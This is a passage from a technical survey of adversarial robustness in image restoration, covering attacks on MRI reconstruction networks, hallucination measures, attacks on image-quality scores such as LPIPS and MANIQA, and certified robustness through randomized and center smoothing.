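| U-Net | Knees, one coil | 55.60 dB | 34.24 dB | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net | Knees, several coils | 50.35 dB | 28.48 dB | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net | Brains, several coils | 61.72 dB | 26.00 dB | 0.76 | 0.68 |
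| VarNet | Knees, several coils | 50.69 dB | 31.70 dB | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| VarNet | Brains, several coils | 60.10 dB | 41.72 dB | 0.10 | 0.98 |

All three scores detect the attack when the clean output is available for comparison, but most of the change they measure probably comes from outside the line. In a 320 × 320 pixel image, a 50 × 2 pixel line would touch fewer than 1% of the SSIM windows and could lower the average SSIM by at most 0.015. The larger falls must come from changes elsewhere, and Buğday and colleagues saw distortions far beyond the line, such as false folds in the brain and altered knee joints.

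On the multi-coil knee data, VarNet's output changed less than U-Net's when measured by PSNR, but more when measured by NRMSE. Both scores are computed from the same squared error, so they disagree because they normalise and average it differently.

Someone who receives a possibly manipulated scan has no clean output to compare it with, so Buğday and colleagues tested whether a classical method could provide the reference instead. They reconstructed each scan with both the network and total-variation minimisation, then calculated PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM between the two results, for both clean and perturbed measurements. The scores of clean and attacked scans overlapped almost completely, so a threshold could not reliably pick out the attacked ones. The only exception was a cluster of SSIM values near 0.1 for U-Net on brain scans, and even there the overlap was too large for reliable detection.

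Suppose the PSNR between the network's output and total variation's is 25 dB on a clean scan, and the PSNR between the network's outputs before and after the attack is 31.7 dB, the average for VarNet on knees. If the two differences are at right angles, the attack lowers the PSNR between the methods by only 0.8 dB, to 24.2 dB. That drop would go unnoticed if the PSNR varies by several decibels from scan to scan.

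The test also depends on total variation not reproducing the false detail. This may not hold, because in the ellipse experiment by Genzel and colleagues, a perturbation designed for a network carried over to total variation. All three scores covered the whole image, so the result does not rule out detection by a local comparison.

It is also unclear how often the line itself appeared. Buğday and colleagues take the final value of their objective, about 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But VarNet's knee images changed by 42% of their signal level while the objective stayed that small, which suggests the pixel values are tiny. Example reconstructions are better evidence, but they don't give a success rate.

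### Overall quality and fine detail

Whole-image scores can still be useful for judging detail. Darestani and colleagues compared their four MRI methods on 22 knee images in which annotations marked real injuries or disease, and calculated the MSE only in the marked region. VarNet recovered these regions best, followed by U-net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation. Ranking the methods by SSIM over the whole image gives the same order.

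The two findings are compatible. Darestani and colleagues compared the average performance of methods on ordinary scans, without an attack. A method that reconstructs most things better usually reconstructs small things better too, so SSIM can help to choose a method. But a high SSIM on one scan doesn't mean that every detail is right. Darestani and colleagues cite a scan from the fastMRI competition on which all the participating networks missed a meniscus tear, a knee cartilage injury that may need surgery. Their ranking is also based on only four kinds of method and 22 images, and a low MSE in a region doesn't guarantee that a doctor could recognise the injury.

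In a second experiment, they placed a 3 × 3 pixel spot of maximum brightness at every position in an image, simulated a scan each time, and measured the error within those nine pixels. VarNet and ℓ1 minimisation both made larger errors when the spot was in a dark part of the image. Since ℓ1 minimisation does not learn from images, training cannot be the only cause of this weakness. If a method lost the spot entirely on a black background but made no other error, the PSNR of a 320 × 320 image would still be 40.6 dB.

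### Measures of hallucination

A score limited to a region works well if someone has marked the region in advance, as in the knee test or the swap attack on millimetre-wave scanners. But usually nobody knows where a false detail will appear. Several measures from 2025 and 2026 are computed over the whole image to detect what their developers call hallucinations. *VHA* (2026) defines these as true content that the restoration loses or alters, or content that it adds without support in the true image.

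Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, give an example from CT. A network that enlarged a scan fourfold turned one continuous loop of bowel into two. The result looked plausible, and only a careful comparison with the reference image exposed the error. Their measure, sFRC, automates this comparison:

1. Cut the restored image and the reference image into matching small patches.
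2. Split each patch into spatial frequencies, from coarse shapes to fine detail.
3. At each level of fineness, calculate the correlation between the two patches. A value of 1 means that the patterns match, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated.
4. Find the frequency at which the correlation first falls below a fixed cutoff.
5. Flag the patch if this frequency is at or below a second threshold, which means that the patches already disagree about fairly coarse structures.

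The second threshold matters because noise makes almost any two patches disagree at the finest level. Kc and colleagues set it using either patches that experts have marked as false or imaging theory. A stricter setting detects more false structures but also flags more correct patches, so an expert still has to check the results. sFRC also detected hallucinations in the output of a conventional method, so they are not confined to neural networks. One limitation is that correlation ignores scale. If a restoration halved the contrast of every structure in a patch, the correlation would still be 1.

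SHAFE, a measure from *HalluGen* (2025), combines the scores of local patches into one number, weighting some patches more than others. Suppose 99 patches have a distance of 1 from the reference and one has a distance of 10. The ordinary average is 1.09. If each patch's weight grows exponentially with its distance, the bad patch dominates and the average rises to 9.9.

VHA checks meaning instead of pixels, using a vision-language model that answers questions about images. Questions based on the true image test whether the restoration preserved its content, and questions based on the restoration test whether the true image supports what was added. VHA compares the probability the model assigns to the same answer for each image. This could catch a changed object that covers few pixels, but only if a question is about that object and the model identifies it correctly.

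People can often spot hallucinations that standard scores miss. *Hallucination Score* (2025) shows super-resolution examples in which PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS and the no-reference score MUSIQ fail to identify the hallucinated output. In one example, LPIPS and SSIM rank different models' outputs first. *CHEM* (2025) points out that what counts as a hallucination depends on perception and knowledge of the subject, so researchers have no objective list against which to test new hallucination measures.

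All of these comparisons except the expert's visual judgment need a reference image. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) estimate the unavoidable error without one. For a given measurement, they look for realistic images that all fit it within the noise. If two such images differ by 10 units, any reconstruction must be at least 5 units from one of them. No method can therefore guarantee an error below half the largest difference between these images. A search through a limited collection of images can miss the two that differ most, so it may underestimate this limit.

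Their theory also explains why checking a reconstruction against its input offers limited protection against false details. A method whose outputs are realistic and fit the measurements can transfer a false detail only if that detail is almost invisible in the measurements, so the consistency test D(f(y)) = y cannot detect it. Iagaru and colleagues prove that any method will produce some small false details if it is too stable, or if it fits the measurements and gives nearly the same answer every time.

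### Raising a quality score without improving the image

In the cases so far, the distance did not reflect an error. An attacker can also target a learned quality score by running the iterative gradient attack described earlier on the quality network to maximise the score.

As in attacks on restoration models, tiny effects add up over many pixels. A colour photograph of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Suppose a score runs from 0 to 1, and moving any one value by one grey level can raise it by one millionth. If every value moves by one grey level in the right direction, the score rises by 0.27, although nobody could see the change.

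The attacker's freedom depends on the type of score. A full-reference measure, such as PSNR or LPIPS, compares an image with its reference. PSNR can rise only if the squared error falls, so an attacker cannot inflate it with a hidden pattern. LPIPS compares network features, which an attacker can bring closer together without making the images look more alike. A no-reference score, such as MUSIQ or MANIQA, uses only the image itself. Meleshin, Chistyakova and colleagues (2025) note in *Robustness as Architecture* that the lack of a reference makes such scores especially vulnerable.

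A score can rise without the image improving, even when there is no deliberate attack. If developers train a restoration model to maximise a score, training follows the same gradients an attacker would use. In *Comparing the Robustness of Modern No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, Antsiferova, Abud and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that optimising LPIPS makes images brighter, which could be harmful in medical imaging. They also warn that developers can exploit weak scores to win competitions. In a 2021 comparison of video compression programs, viewers did not prefer the programs that did best on VMAF, a learned score.

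### The MSU benchmark

MSU, Moscow State University, runs a public benchmark of how easily attacks can raise quality scores. For the published comparison, Antsiferova and colleagues ran nine attacks on 15 no-reference scores. Some attacks computed a new perturbation for each image, while others added one fixed pattern to every image. The benchmark first rescales each score so that its values on unattacked images lie between 0 and 1, and then adjusts for differences in how the scores are distributed. With Q(a) for the score of an original image a and Q(a′) for that of its attacked version, the two main results are

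absolute gain = average of Q(a′) − Q(a)

robustness score = average of log₁₀( max{1 − Q(a′), Q(a)} / |Q(a′) − Q(a)| )

Absolute gain is the average rise in the score. Unlike the gain of a restoration model, it is not divided by the size of the perturbation. The robustness score is the base-10 logarithm of the room available on the scale divided by the change in the score. If an attack raises a score from 0.5 to 0.6, the ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, and the robustness score is 0.70. A robustness score of 1 means that the room is ten times the change, and a negative score means that the change exceeds the room.

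The table shows seven of the 15 results, averaged over attacks and test sets.

| Quality score | Absolute gain | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | 0.986 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | 1.152 |
| RANK-IQA | 0.184 | 0.843 |
| META-IQA | 0.241 | 1.168 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.702 |
| LINEARITY | 0.683 | 0.267 |
| FPR | 2.591 | −0.229 |

FPR is the most vulnerable by both absolute gain and robustness score. On average, the attacks raise it by more than two and a half times the range of its values on unattacked images. MANIQA has the smallest absolute gain. META-IQA has the best robustness score, although its absolute gain is more than twice MANIQA's.

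The two measures can disagree because the logarithm is large for images on which an attack achieves almost nothing. Suppose an attack raises one quality score from 0.5 to 0.6 on every image, and raises another from 0.5 to 0.501 on half the images and to 0.9 on the rest. The second has twice the average absolute gain, 0.2 against 0.1, but also twice the robustness score, 1.4 against 0.7. Anyone worried about the worst cases should prefer the first quality score.

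Absolute gain has a different weakness in that rises and falls cancel out. Some fixed-pattern attacks lowered MANIQA instead of raising it. With a distance between the distributions of values before and after the attack, falls do not completely cancel rises. This distance is 0.175 for MANIQA and equals the absolute gain for most other scores.

A metric can resist attack without being accurate, as can a restoration model that always returns grey. MANIQA did well in this benchmark but agreed only weakly with human ratings in the study by Yin and colleagues.

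Absolute values from different tests are not comparable either. Meleshin and colleagues attacked LINEARITY in their own setup and found an absolute gain of 0.409 and a robustness score of 0.012. Compared with the MSU results, LINEARITY looks more robust by absolute gain but less robust by robustness score. Training on attacked images lowered the absolute gain to −0.209, so attacks meant to raise LINEARITY's quality score now lowered it on average. The training also reduced the rank correlation with human ratings from 0.926 to 0.855. Meleshin and colleagues also changed the network's architecture to stop one of its later layers from amplifying perturbations. This kept the correlation at 0.923 but lowered the absolute gain only to 0.289.

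### Attacks on LPIPS and other full-reference measures

Gushchin, Vatolin and Antsiferova (2026), from the group behind the MSU benchmark, attacked three full-reference measures in *BiRQA*, including LPIPS, TOPIQ and their own measure, BiRQA. They perturbed each distorted image but not the reference image it is compared with. The test images came from KADID-10k, a collection of 10,125 distorted images with human ratings. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and the ratings, with a perturbation budget of 8/255 per pixel.

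| Measure | No attack | FGSM, one step | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.893 | 0.542 | 0.260 | 0.239 |
| TOPIQ | 0.938 | 0.524 | 0.284 | 0.269 |
| BiRQA | 0.954 | 0.568 | 0.295 | 0.350 |
| LPIPS, anchored training | 0.860 | 0.751 | 0.578 | 0.532 |
| BiRQA, anchored training | 0.941 | 0.832 | 0.610 | 0.597 |

Without special training, all three measures lose most of their agreement with people under the two stronger attacks. A one-step test alone would have made them look much more robust. When Gushchin and colleagues raised the budget of the one-step attack from 2/255 to 10/255, BiRQA kept a higher correlation than LPIPS and TOPIQ, and anchored training reduced the loss of correlation for all three.

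An attacked image may look slightly worse than the original, so its old quality rating is no longer exactly right. Classifiers do not have this problem, because an attacked photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Anchored training therefore leaves some images in each batch clean to serve as anchors. It penalises the measure if an attacked image's score passes that of an anchor which people rated just above or below the original image. The penalty depends only on the order of the scores, so the attacked image does not need a new rating.

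Rank correlation does not detect every kind of manipulation. If an attack raised the scores of all images by the same amount, their order and the correlation would not change, however large the gain. But if only one competitor manipulated its images, even a modest rise in their scores could move it to the top of a ranking.

A second test used pairs of altered image patches for which people had already chosen the patch closer to the original. LPIPS's choice matched theirs 74.2% of the time without an attack and 13.5% of the time under AutoAttack. The second figure is far below the 50% expected from random guessing because the attack reversed most of LPIPS's choices.

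These attacks added the perturbation directly to the image being judged. In a robustness test of a restoration model, the attacker can change the output only by changing the model's input. LPIPS values from an attack that maximises the L2 shift in the output are therefore not automatically suspect. They become doubtful if the restoration model was trained to optimise LPIPS or the attack targeted LPIPS itself.

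Replacing learned measures with PSNR would avoid manipulation but lose much of the agreement with human judgement. On PIPAL, a collection of 23,200 distorted images, Gushchin and colleagues report that the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.249 for PSNR, 0.361 for SSIM, 0.595 for LPIPS and 0.822 for BiRQA.

### Reporting several distances

Reporting PSNR alongside a learned score can expose simple manipulation. If a change in training improves LPIPS but lowers PSNR, readers know to look at the images. The restorations may have gained convincing texture, or the model may have learned to exploit LPIPS.

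This protection fails against someone who takes the second measure into account. One of the attacks in the MSU benchmark, MADC, raises a quality score while holding the MSE between the original and attacked images fixed. At each step, it computes the gradient of the score and removes the part that would change the MSE:

g₁ − ((g₂·g₁)/(g₂·g₂))·g₂

where g₁ is the gradient of the score and g₂ that of the MSE. Small corrections then bring the MSE back to its fixed value. The same approach could hold five measures almost constant by removing five directions, and a photograph with 268,203 values would still leave the attacker 268,198.

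Using several distances doesn't help if they share a weakness. PSNR and NRMSE both depend on the total squared error, and SSIM is also averaged over the whole image, so all three scores can be good despite the same false spot. Adding the score of the worst patch is more useful than adding another average, because it would reveal the 10 × 10 spot. But the worst patch of a correct restoration may also score low, for example where fine texture is slightly out of place, so someone still has to look at the patch.

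Measuring an attack's result with extra distances does not make the attack more thorough. If a search maximises L2 output shift, the LPIPS value of its result is only a lower bound on the worst perceptual damage possible within the budget. To compare the worst cases under both measures, researchers have to run a separate attack for each.

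## How do these metrics compare with accuracy-based measures?

Accuracy-based measures count how often a model fails, while image distances measure how much damage an attack does. Researchers can convert distances into failure counts by setting a pass mark, such as 25 dB, but changing the mark can reverse the ranking of models. They can also check whether a classifier, a text-recognition program or a person still gets the right answer from the restored image. This is closer to what users care about, but the classifier, program or person may misread an image that the model restored well.

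### Measures for classifiers

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attack achieves its goal, and papers differ on which images to include. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 images correctly, and an attack leaves only 20 of those correct. Robust accuracy is 20%. The attack success rate is 80% if every wrong label counts. It is 75% if the researcher leaves out the 20 images that were mislabeled before the attack, because the attack then succeeded on 60 of 80.

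The definition of attack success can also vary. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, study a network that looks for faint objects in CT images. Their attacks aim to change the network's prediction, whether or not it was correct. A success rate defined this way is the classification equivalent of output shift, while robust accuracy corresponds to attacked error. A classifier that gives every image the same label has a success rate of zero.

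Mean corruption error covers damage that nobody designed against a particular model, such as noise, blur or compression. For each kind of damage, researchers calculate

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates) / (sum of a baseline's error rates)

where each sum usually runs over five strengths of damage. The baseline is usually AlexNet, an early neural network for classifying images. If the model's five error rates add up to 150 percentage points and AlexNet's add up to 300, the corruption error is 50%. Mean corruption error is the average over all kinds of damage.

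Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly, with a proof that no perturbation within a stated radius changes the label. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) distinguishes such guarantees from empirical tests because an attack may miss the most damaging perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit. If a classifier keeps 60% accuracy under attack and has 40% certified accuracy for the same perturbations, its true robust accuracy is between 40% and 60%.

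### Counting failures and measuring damage

| Property | Accuracy-based measures | Image distances |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Percentages, usually from 0 to 100%, though mean corruption error can exceed 100% | Decibels for PSNR, and different unitless scales for SSIM, LPIPS and FID |
| Natural failure threshold | A wrong label | None |
| Sensitivity to small damage | None until the label changes | Almost any change affects the value |
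| Comparability across tasks | Fair, if the number of labels and the attacks are similar | Poor, because a good value for one task may be a bad one for another |
| Rare disasters | Each counts as one failure, however severe | Depends on the average: mean PSNR gives them little weight, mean squared error a lot |

How good an accuracy percentage is depends partly on the number of labels. A classifier with 60% robust accuracy does little better than guessing between two equally common labels, but far better than guessing among 1,000. PSNR takes even more context to interpret. A result of 28 dB is poor for a denoiser whose input was already at 27 dB, but may be excellent for a fourfold enlargement of fine texture.

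Accuracy also doesn't measure how bad an error is. A classifier that mistakes a cat for a lynx loses as much accuracy as one that mistakes it for a lorry. With an image distance, a researcher can distinguish a slightly blurred output from a destroyed one.

### What a pass mark does

Suppose two restoration models process the same ten images under attack. Model A scores 28 dB on every image, and model B scores 33 dB on eight and 8 dB on two.

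| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average PSNR | 28 dB | 28 dB |
| Images that pass at 25 dB | 100% | 80% |
| Images that pass at 30 dB | 0% | 80% |
| PSNR after averaging the squared errors | 28 dB | 14.9 dB |

The two models have the same average PSNR, but model A has more images that pass at a mark of 25 dB, and model B has more at 30 dB. Either mark can be reasonable, depending on how the images will be used. Someone who needs every image to be usable may prefer A, while someone who can discard two failures and wants the rest to be sharp may prefer B.

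Model A does much better than model B in the last row. Model B's MSE is about 33 on the eight good images and 10,306 on the two bad ones, for an average of 2,087, or 14.9 dB. The two bad images contribute 99% of the total error. Averaging the decibel values instead is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the MSEs, as it is for gains, so low errors on the good images can offset high errors on the bad ones.

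A pass mark also makes some changes look larger than they are. If another attack lowered all of model A's scores from 28 to 24.9 dB, its pass rate at 25 dB would fall from 100% to zero. An attack that lowered all of a third model's scores from 45 to 26 dB would do far more damage without changing its pass rate.

Reporting the pass rate at every PSNR threshold avoids having to choose one arbitrarily. Suppose model A passes 100% of images at thresholds up to 28 dB and none above, while model B passes 100% up to 8 dB, 80% from there to 33 dB, and none above. If we plot pass rate against threshold, the area under each curve is the model's average PSNR, which is 28 dB for A and 8 + 0.8 × 25 = 28 dB for B. The curves therefore include the information in the average and also show the bad cases that tail statistics describe.

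If a single pass mark is necessary, it should come from the intended use. The acceptance rates in SEAL use a small trained network as the standard, while Balli and colleagues base their standard on people. Their network predicts an object's position, which can be wrong by any distance, so they convert the distance into a score from 0 for a correct location to 2 for a miss. They set the boundaries between scores by how widely human observers' answers spread for objects of each size. Restoration researchers could similarly set a pass mark at the PSNR where people begin to misread text or fail to recognise a face.

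### Accuracy on a downstream task

A more direct approach is to give the restored image to the person or program that will use it and count the correct answers. A text reader gets each word right or wrong, so there is again a natural threshold for failure. The text-recognition test on LIIF and the test in which observers misread a score card both used this approach.

Ohayon and colleagues attacked GFPGAN, trying to make a downstream classifier label 1,000 restored faces as female. The attack ran for 100 steps, using gradients passed back through both the classifier and GFPGAN. For comparison, they trained RRDB on the same face data to minimise only the absolute pixel error, which tends to produce blurrier faces. A separate classifier then labelled all the images.

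| Images | GFPGAN, labelled female | RRDB, labelled female |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 61.2% | 61.2% |
| Clean restorations | 63.3% | 59.1% |
| Attacked restorations | 72.2% | 56.9% |

For GFPGAN, the number of faces not labelled female fell from 367 to 278, so at least 89 of the 367 (24%) switched. The number could be higher, because faces that switched in the other direction would cancel some of the change. For RRDB, the share of faces labelled female fell by 2.2 percentage points, although the attack was meant to raise it. Ohayon and colleagues also tried to make faces look older, and GFPGAN was again more vulnerable than RRDB.

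These percentages describe the whole group, so they are not robust accuracy. If restoration made 50 men look like women and 50 women look like men, the share labelled female would stay the same. To calculate robust accuracy, a researcher would compare the label of each attacked restoration with that of the original photograph. The clean share of 63.3% is close to the original 61.2%, but that does not show how many faces kept their label.

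The experiment still tests for one specific change in content, which PSNR cannot do. PSNR does not distinguish between a large output shift caused by noise, a change of background or a face that appears to belong to someone else. The classifier would miss most other changes in content, such as a different eye colour or a missing scar, so a good score on one task does not mean that the restoration is safe for another.

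### When the judge is what fails

A downstream model can itself be vulnerable to small perturbations. If its output changes, either the restoration model has altered the image's content or the downstream model has reacted to a pattern that people would ignore.

In *Deep Image Destruction*, Choi and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for the denoiser DnCNN. Added directly to the inputs of the classifier MobileNetV2, with no restoration step, it fooled the classifier almost 50% of the time. If a denoiser let such a pattern through at its original strength, the output would still look much like the input, but a downstream classifier could mislabel many images. Perturbations usually transferred less well between restoration models and classifiers, and those made for classifiers had little effect on DnCNN.

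The CT study by Balli and colleagues shows that a specialised evaluation network can be fragile. Their network is a model observer, which stands in for people when hospitals assess image quality. It learned from human ratings of whether a faint cylinder was visible in a plastic test object and where it was. The attacks perturbed images that conventional methods had already reconstructed, so all the failures came from the model observer.

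A one-step attack with an imperceptible perturbation changed the visibility rating in up to about 75% of cases. Location was harder to attack, with success rates of about 25% for small perturbations and 42% for moderate ones. A slower attack that searched for the smallest effective perturbation succeeded in 52% of cases against the rating and 55% against the location. A hospital that used this network to judge attacked reconstructions might blame the reconstruction method for errors that a human observer would not make.

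Training the judge on attacked images reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. The success rate of the slower attack on the rating fell from 52% to 7%, or to 13% when training also included attacks on location. The judge's agreement with human observers did not get noticeably worse. But the one-step attack still succeeded about 60% of the time at its most effective strength.

The GFPGAN experiment includes safeguards against the same problem. The final classifier played no part in the search, so the attack could not exploit its weaknesses directly. The same classifier also judged RRDB's output, and the share it labelled female did not rise. Some of GFPGAN's attacked faces visibly gained make-up or jewellery. These results suggest that GFPGAN changed the faces rather than just passing on a pattern that fooled the classifier. The classifier's errors could still explain part of the result,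 because weaknesses can carry over from one classifier to another, and RRDB's blurrier output might remove such a pattern.

Evaluators can also attack the judge alone by adding perturbations to the reference images. If it fails just as often without the restoration model, the downstream test provides little information about restoration. People can also check a sample of the attacked outputs. If a text-recognition program fails on half of them but people can still read almost all of them, the program is the main weakness.

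### How a certificate works for labels

All the tests so far depend on attacks that researchers have tried, but a certificate covers every perturbation within a given radius. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) defines certified robustness for a classifier as a mathematical guarantee that the predicted class stays the same under all of these perturbations.

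The main method for large networks, randomized smoothing, takes a vote. It adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, runs the classifier on each, and returns the most common label. If the top label wins a share p₁ of the votes and the runner-up a share p₂, *Position* (2025) gives the certified radius as

r = (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and shares of 90% and 10%, the radius is 0.64. On a grey image of 100 × 100 pixels, this covers a change of 1.6 grey levels in every pixel. In practice, the shares are estimates from a limited number of votes, so the method uses a cautious lower limit for p₁ and an upper limit for p₂.

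The noise makes the guarantee possible. Moving the image a short distance also moves its cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap heavily. For any yes-or-no property that a share p of the copies has, a perturbation of size ε cannot lower the share below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

If 90% of the copies have the property and ε equals σ, at least 61% still have it after the perturbation. The property can be that the classifier labels the image "cat", or that the restored image is close to a given image.

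### Center smoothing

Nobody can sensibly guarantee that a restored image will stay exactly the same, so Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, guarantee a maximum output shift. With g for the smoothed model, the certificate has the form

d(g(y+δ), g(y)) ≤ ε₂ for every δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε₁

where d is a distance between outputs. Their standard procedure is:

1. Run the original model on 10,000 noisy copies of the input.
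2. Return the output with the smallest median distance to the others. This approximates the centre of the smallest ball that contains half of the outputs.
3. Use a new set of 10,000 noisy copies to check that the ball really contains about half. Otherwise, return no answer.
4. Run the model on another 1,000,000 noisy copies and measure how far each output is from the returned image.
5. Find the radius R that contains a share p = Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.55) + ε₁/σ) of these outputs, with a small addition to p for sampling error.
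6. Certify ε₂ = 3R.

The 0.55 in step 5 is one half plus a safety margin. If ε₁ is twice σ, p is 98.3%, so a ball that contains 98.3% of the outputs before the perturbation must contain at least 55% of the outputs after it.

If the method could find the exact centres, this would limit the shift to 2R. After the attack, the ball of radius R around the old centre still contains more than half of the outputs. The smallest ball around the new centre contains at least half and is no larger, so the two balls share an output. By the triangle inequality, their centres are then at most 2R apart. Step 2 finds only an approximate centre, which raises the limit to 3R. If R is an RMS distance of 4 grey levels, the certificate allows a shift of up to 12 grey levels.

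Center smoothing suits restoration because step 2 chooses an actual output, whereas averaging several sharp but different faces would produce a blur. The method also works with many distances. LPIPS satisfies only a weaker form of the triangle inequality, so Kumar and Goldstein have to certify 10R instead of 3R. Applying the same argument to the square root of LPIPS and squaring the result would give 9R.

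### What center smoothing guarantees in practice

Kumar and Goldstein tested 50 examples per task, and each guarantee holds with 99% confidence. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed an overlap of at least 80% between the clean and attacked boxes, at input radii up to 0.5. In the test closest to restoration, they reconstructed tiny images of digits and objects from 256 measurements each, with input radii from 0.2 to 1.0.

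Total variation distance, the metric used for the reconstruction outputs, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels in the image f(y+δ) − f(y). A uniform change in brightness has a distance of zero, so the certificate would not limit such a change. In all the experiments, the certified shift grew with the input radius. The distance between the original model's output and the smoothed one also grew but stayed well below the certified shift.

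The certificate limits output shift, not error, so a constant grey output would get a perfect one. For a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, a bound on the attacked error needs two more terms:

attacked error ≤ clean error of the original model + change caused by smoothing + ε₂

The perturbations covered are also much smaller than those in most attacks on restoration models. On a colour photograph of 512 × 512 pixels, a change of 8 grey levels in every value has an L2 size of 27.8 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Covering this change with ε₁ at twice σ would require noise with a standard deviation of 13.9, almost 14 times the full pixel range, which would make any photograph unrecognisable. Raising ε₁ to three times σ does not help, because the share required in step 5, including the allowance for sampling error, then exceeds 100%.

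Computing time is another limit. Each example took one to three minutes on one graphics card, but the models were small or fast. At a tenth of a second per image, a restoration model would need about 28 hours for the million runs in step 4.

### Guarantees for models that output numbers

Continuous outputs cause the same difficulty in regression, where a model predicts numbers such as angles or positions. *FS-IQA* (2025), which certifies image-quality scores, describes guarantees for continuous outputs as fundamentally harder to develop than those for labels.

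A simple approach is to average a model's predictions over many noisy copies of the input. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) applies this to predicted paths, and the original model needs no retraining. But the guaranteed limits on how far the average can move can be very loose. Suppose a restoration model outputs an average of 100 for one pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. For a perturbation as large as σ, the standard deviation of the noise, the standard bound guarantees only that the average stays between 26 and 195. The bound is this wide even if the noisy predictions hardly vary, because it depends on the full range of possible values.

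Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use the median instead. After a perturbation of size ε, the median must stay between two percentiles of the original noisy predictions:

Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ)

When ε equals σ, these are the 16th and 84th percentiles. If the example pixel's values at those percentiles are 97 and 104, no such attack can move its median outside that range.

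Certifying every pixel separately would still be awkward for a whole image. With a simple correction, keeping the total risk of a false guarantee at 1% across 262,144 pixels means limiting the risk to about 0.000004% per pixel. The bounds also allow every pixel to reach its worst value at once, although there may be no single perturbation that can cause this. Center smoothing avoids both problems by certifying one distance for the whole output.

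Chiang and colleagues use their bounds to certify object detectors. Among the boxes allowed by the coordinate bounds, they find the one that overlaps the true box least, and call the detection "certifiably correct" if that overlap is large enough. This restores certified accuracy as a measure, but it requires choosing an overlap threshold.

Later methods also need a tolerance. *RS-Reg* (Miri Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) defines robustness through the probability that an output is acceptable. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Miri Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) extends smoothing to unbounded outputs and discards extreme predictions. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) criticizes both guarantees for comparing the attacked result with the original model's prediction, when the user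 receives the smoothed prediction.

Their own guarantee compares two smoothed predictions. In its simplest form, it uses only the variance C of the original model's predictions under noise. For a tolerance t, the certified radius is

R = σ·√(ln(1 + t²/C))

The radius is 0.63 when σ is 0.5, the tolerance is 10° and the predictions have a standard deviation of 5°. It shrinks to 0.24 if the standard deviation rises to 20°. A stronger version also uses the smoothed model's gradient and the known range of its outputs.

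Zhang and Frank tested the stronger version on a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. At a radius of 0.15, it had a certified accuracy of 95% on 100 digits, compared with 39% for α-smoothing. At 0.25, the figures fell to 5% and 0%. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 10° of the true angle, and the certificate limited any further change to 10°. An attacked prediction could therefore be up to 20° wrong and still count as certified and correct. This cannot happen with labels, because a correct label that does not change is still correct.

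They also ran projected gradient descent to see how conservative the certificates were. For the 82 digits on which the search found a failure within its limit, the perturbation was on average 3.4 times as large as the certified radius. If a certificate is correct, the true safe radius lies between those two values. But for two digits, the attack succeeded inside the certified radius, in one case at only 39% of it. The certificates depend on estimates from random samples, so a small share of them can be wrong.

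A model can have a large certified radius and still make inaccurate predictions. In a second test, which involved estimating people's ages to within six years, the method reached an average radius of 2.15, compared with 0.82 for α-smoothing. Both methods used noise with a standard deviation of three quarters of the full pixel range, so readers also need to know the smoothed model's error on clean photographs.

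## Does better restoration cost robustness?

Better restoration can mean lower error or more realistic images, and these affect robustness differently. A model with lower error on undisturbed inputs is often more accurate under attack too, and accuracy on undisturbed inputs conflicts with accuracy under attack only near the lowest achievable error. Greater realism can reduce robustness far more. A deterministic model, which always gives the same output for the same input, becomes extremely sensitive to some small input changes as its outputs become both realistic and faithful to their inputs. Models that draw random samples can avoid this sensitivity, but they have higher error.

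### Lower error

A one-pixel example is enough to work out both costs. The true value X and the noise N are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model receives Y = X + N and multiplies it by a fixed number, f(y) = ay, so its gain is a for every perturbation. Its mean squared error without an attack is

clean error = average of (aY − X)² = (1 − a)² + a²

The first term is the part of the signal that the denoiser removes, and the second is the noise that it lets through.

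An attacker who can shift the input by up to 0.5 pushes the output another 0.5a away from X. Write s for the square root of the clean error. Since the average absolute value of a normal variable is 0.80 times its standard deviation,

attacked error = average of (|aY − X| + 0.5a)² ≈ s² + 0.80·a·s + 0.25a²

| a | Clean error | Attacked error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.35 | 0.545 | 0.782 |
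| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.845 |
| 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 | 0.586 | 1.143 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.048 |

The clean error is lowest at a = 0.5, while the attacked error is lowest near a = 0.35. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.35 reduces the attacked error by 7% but raises the clean error by 9%, which is the accuracy-robustness trade-off.

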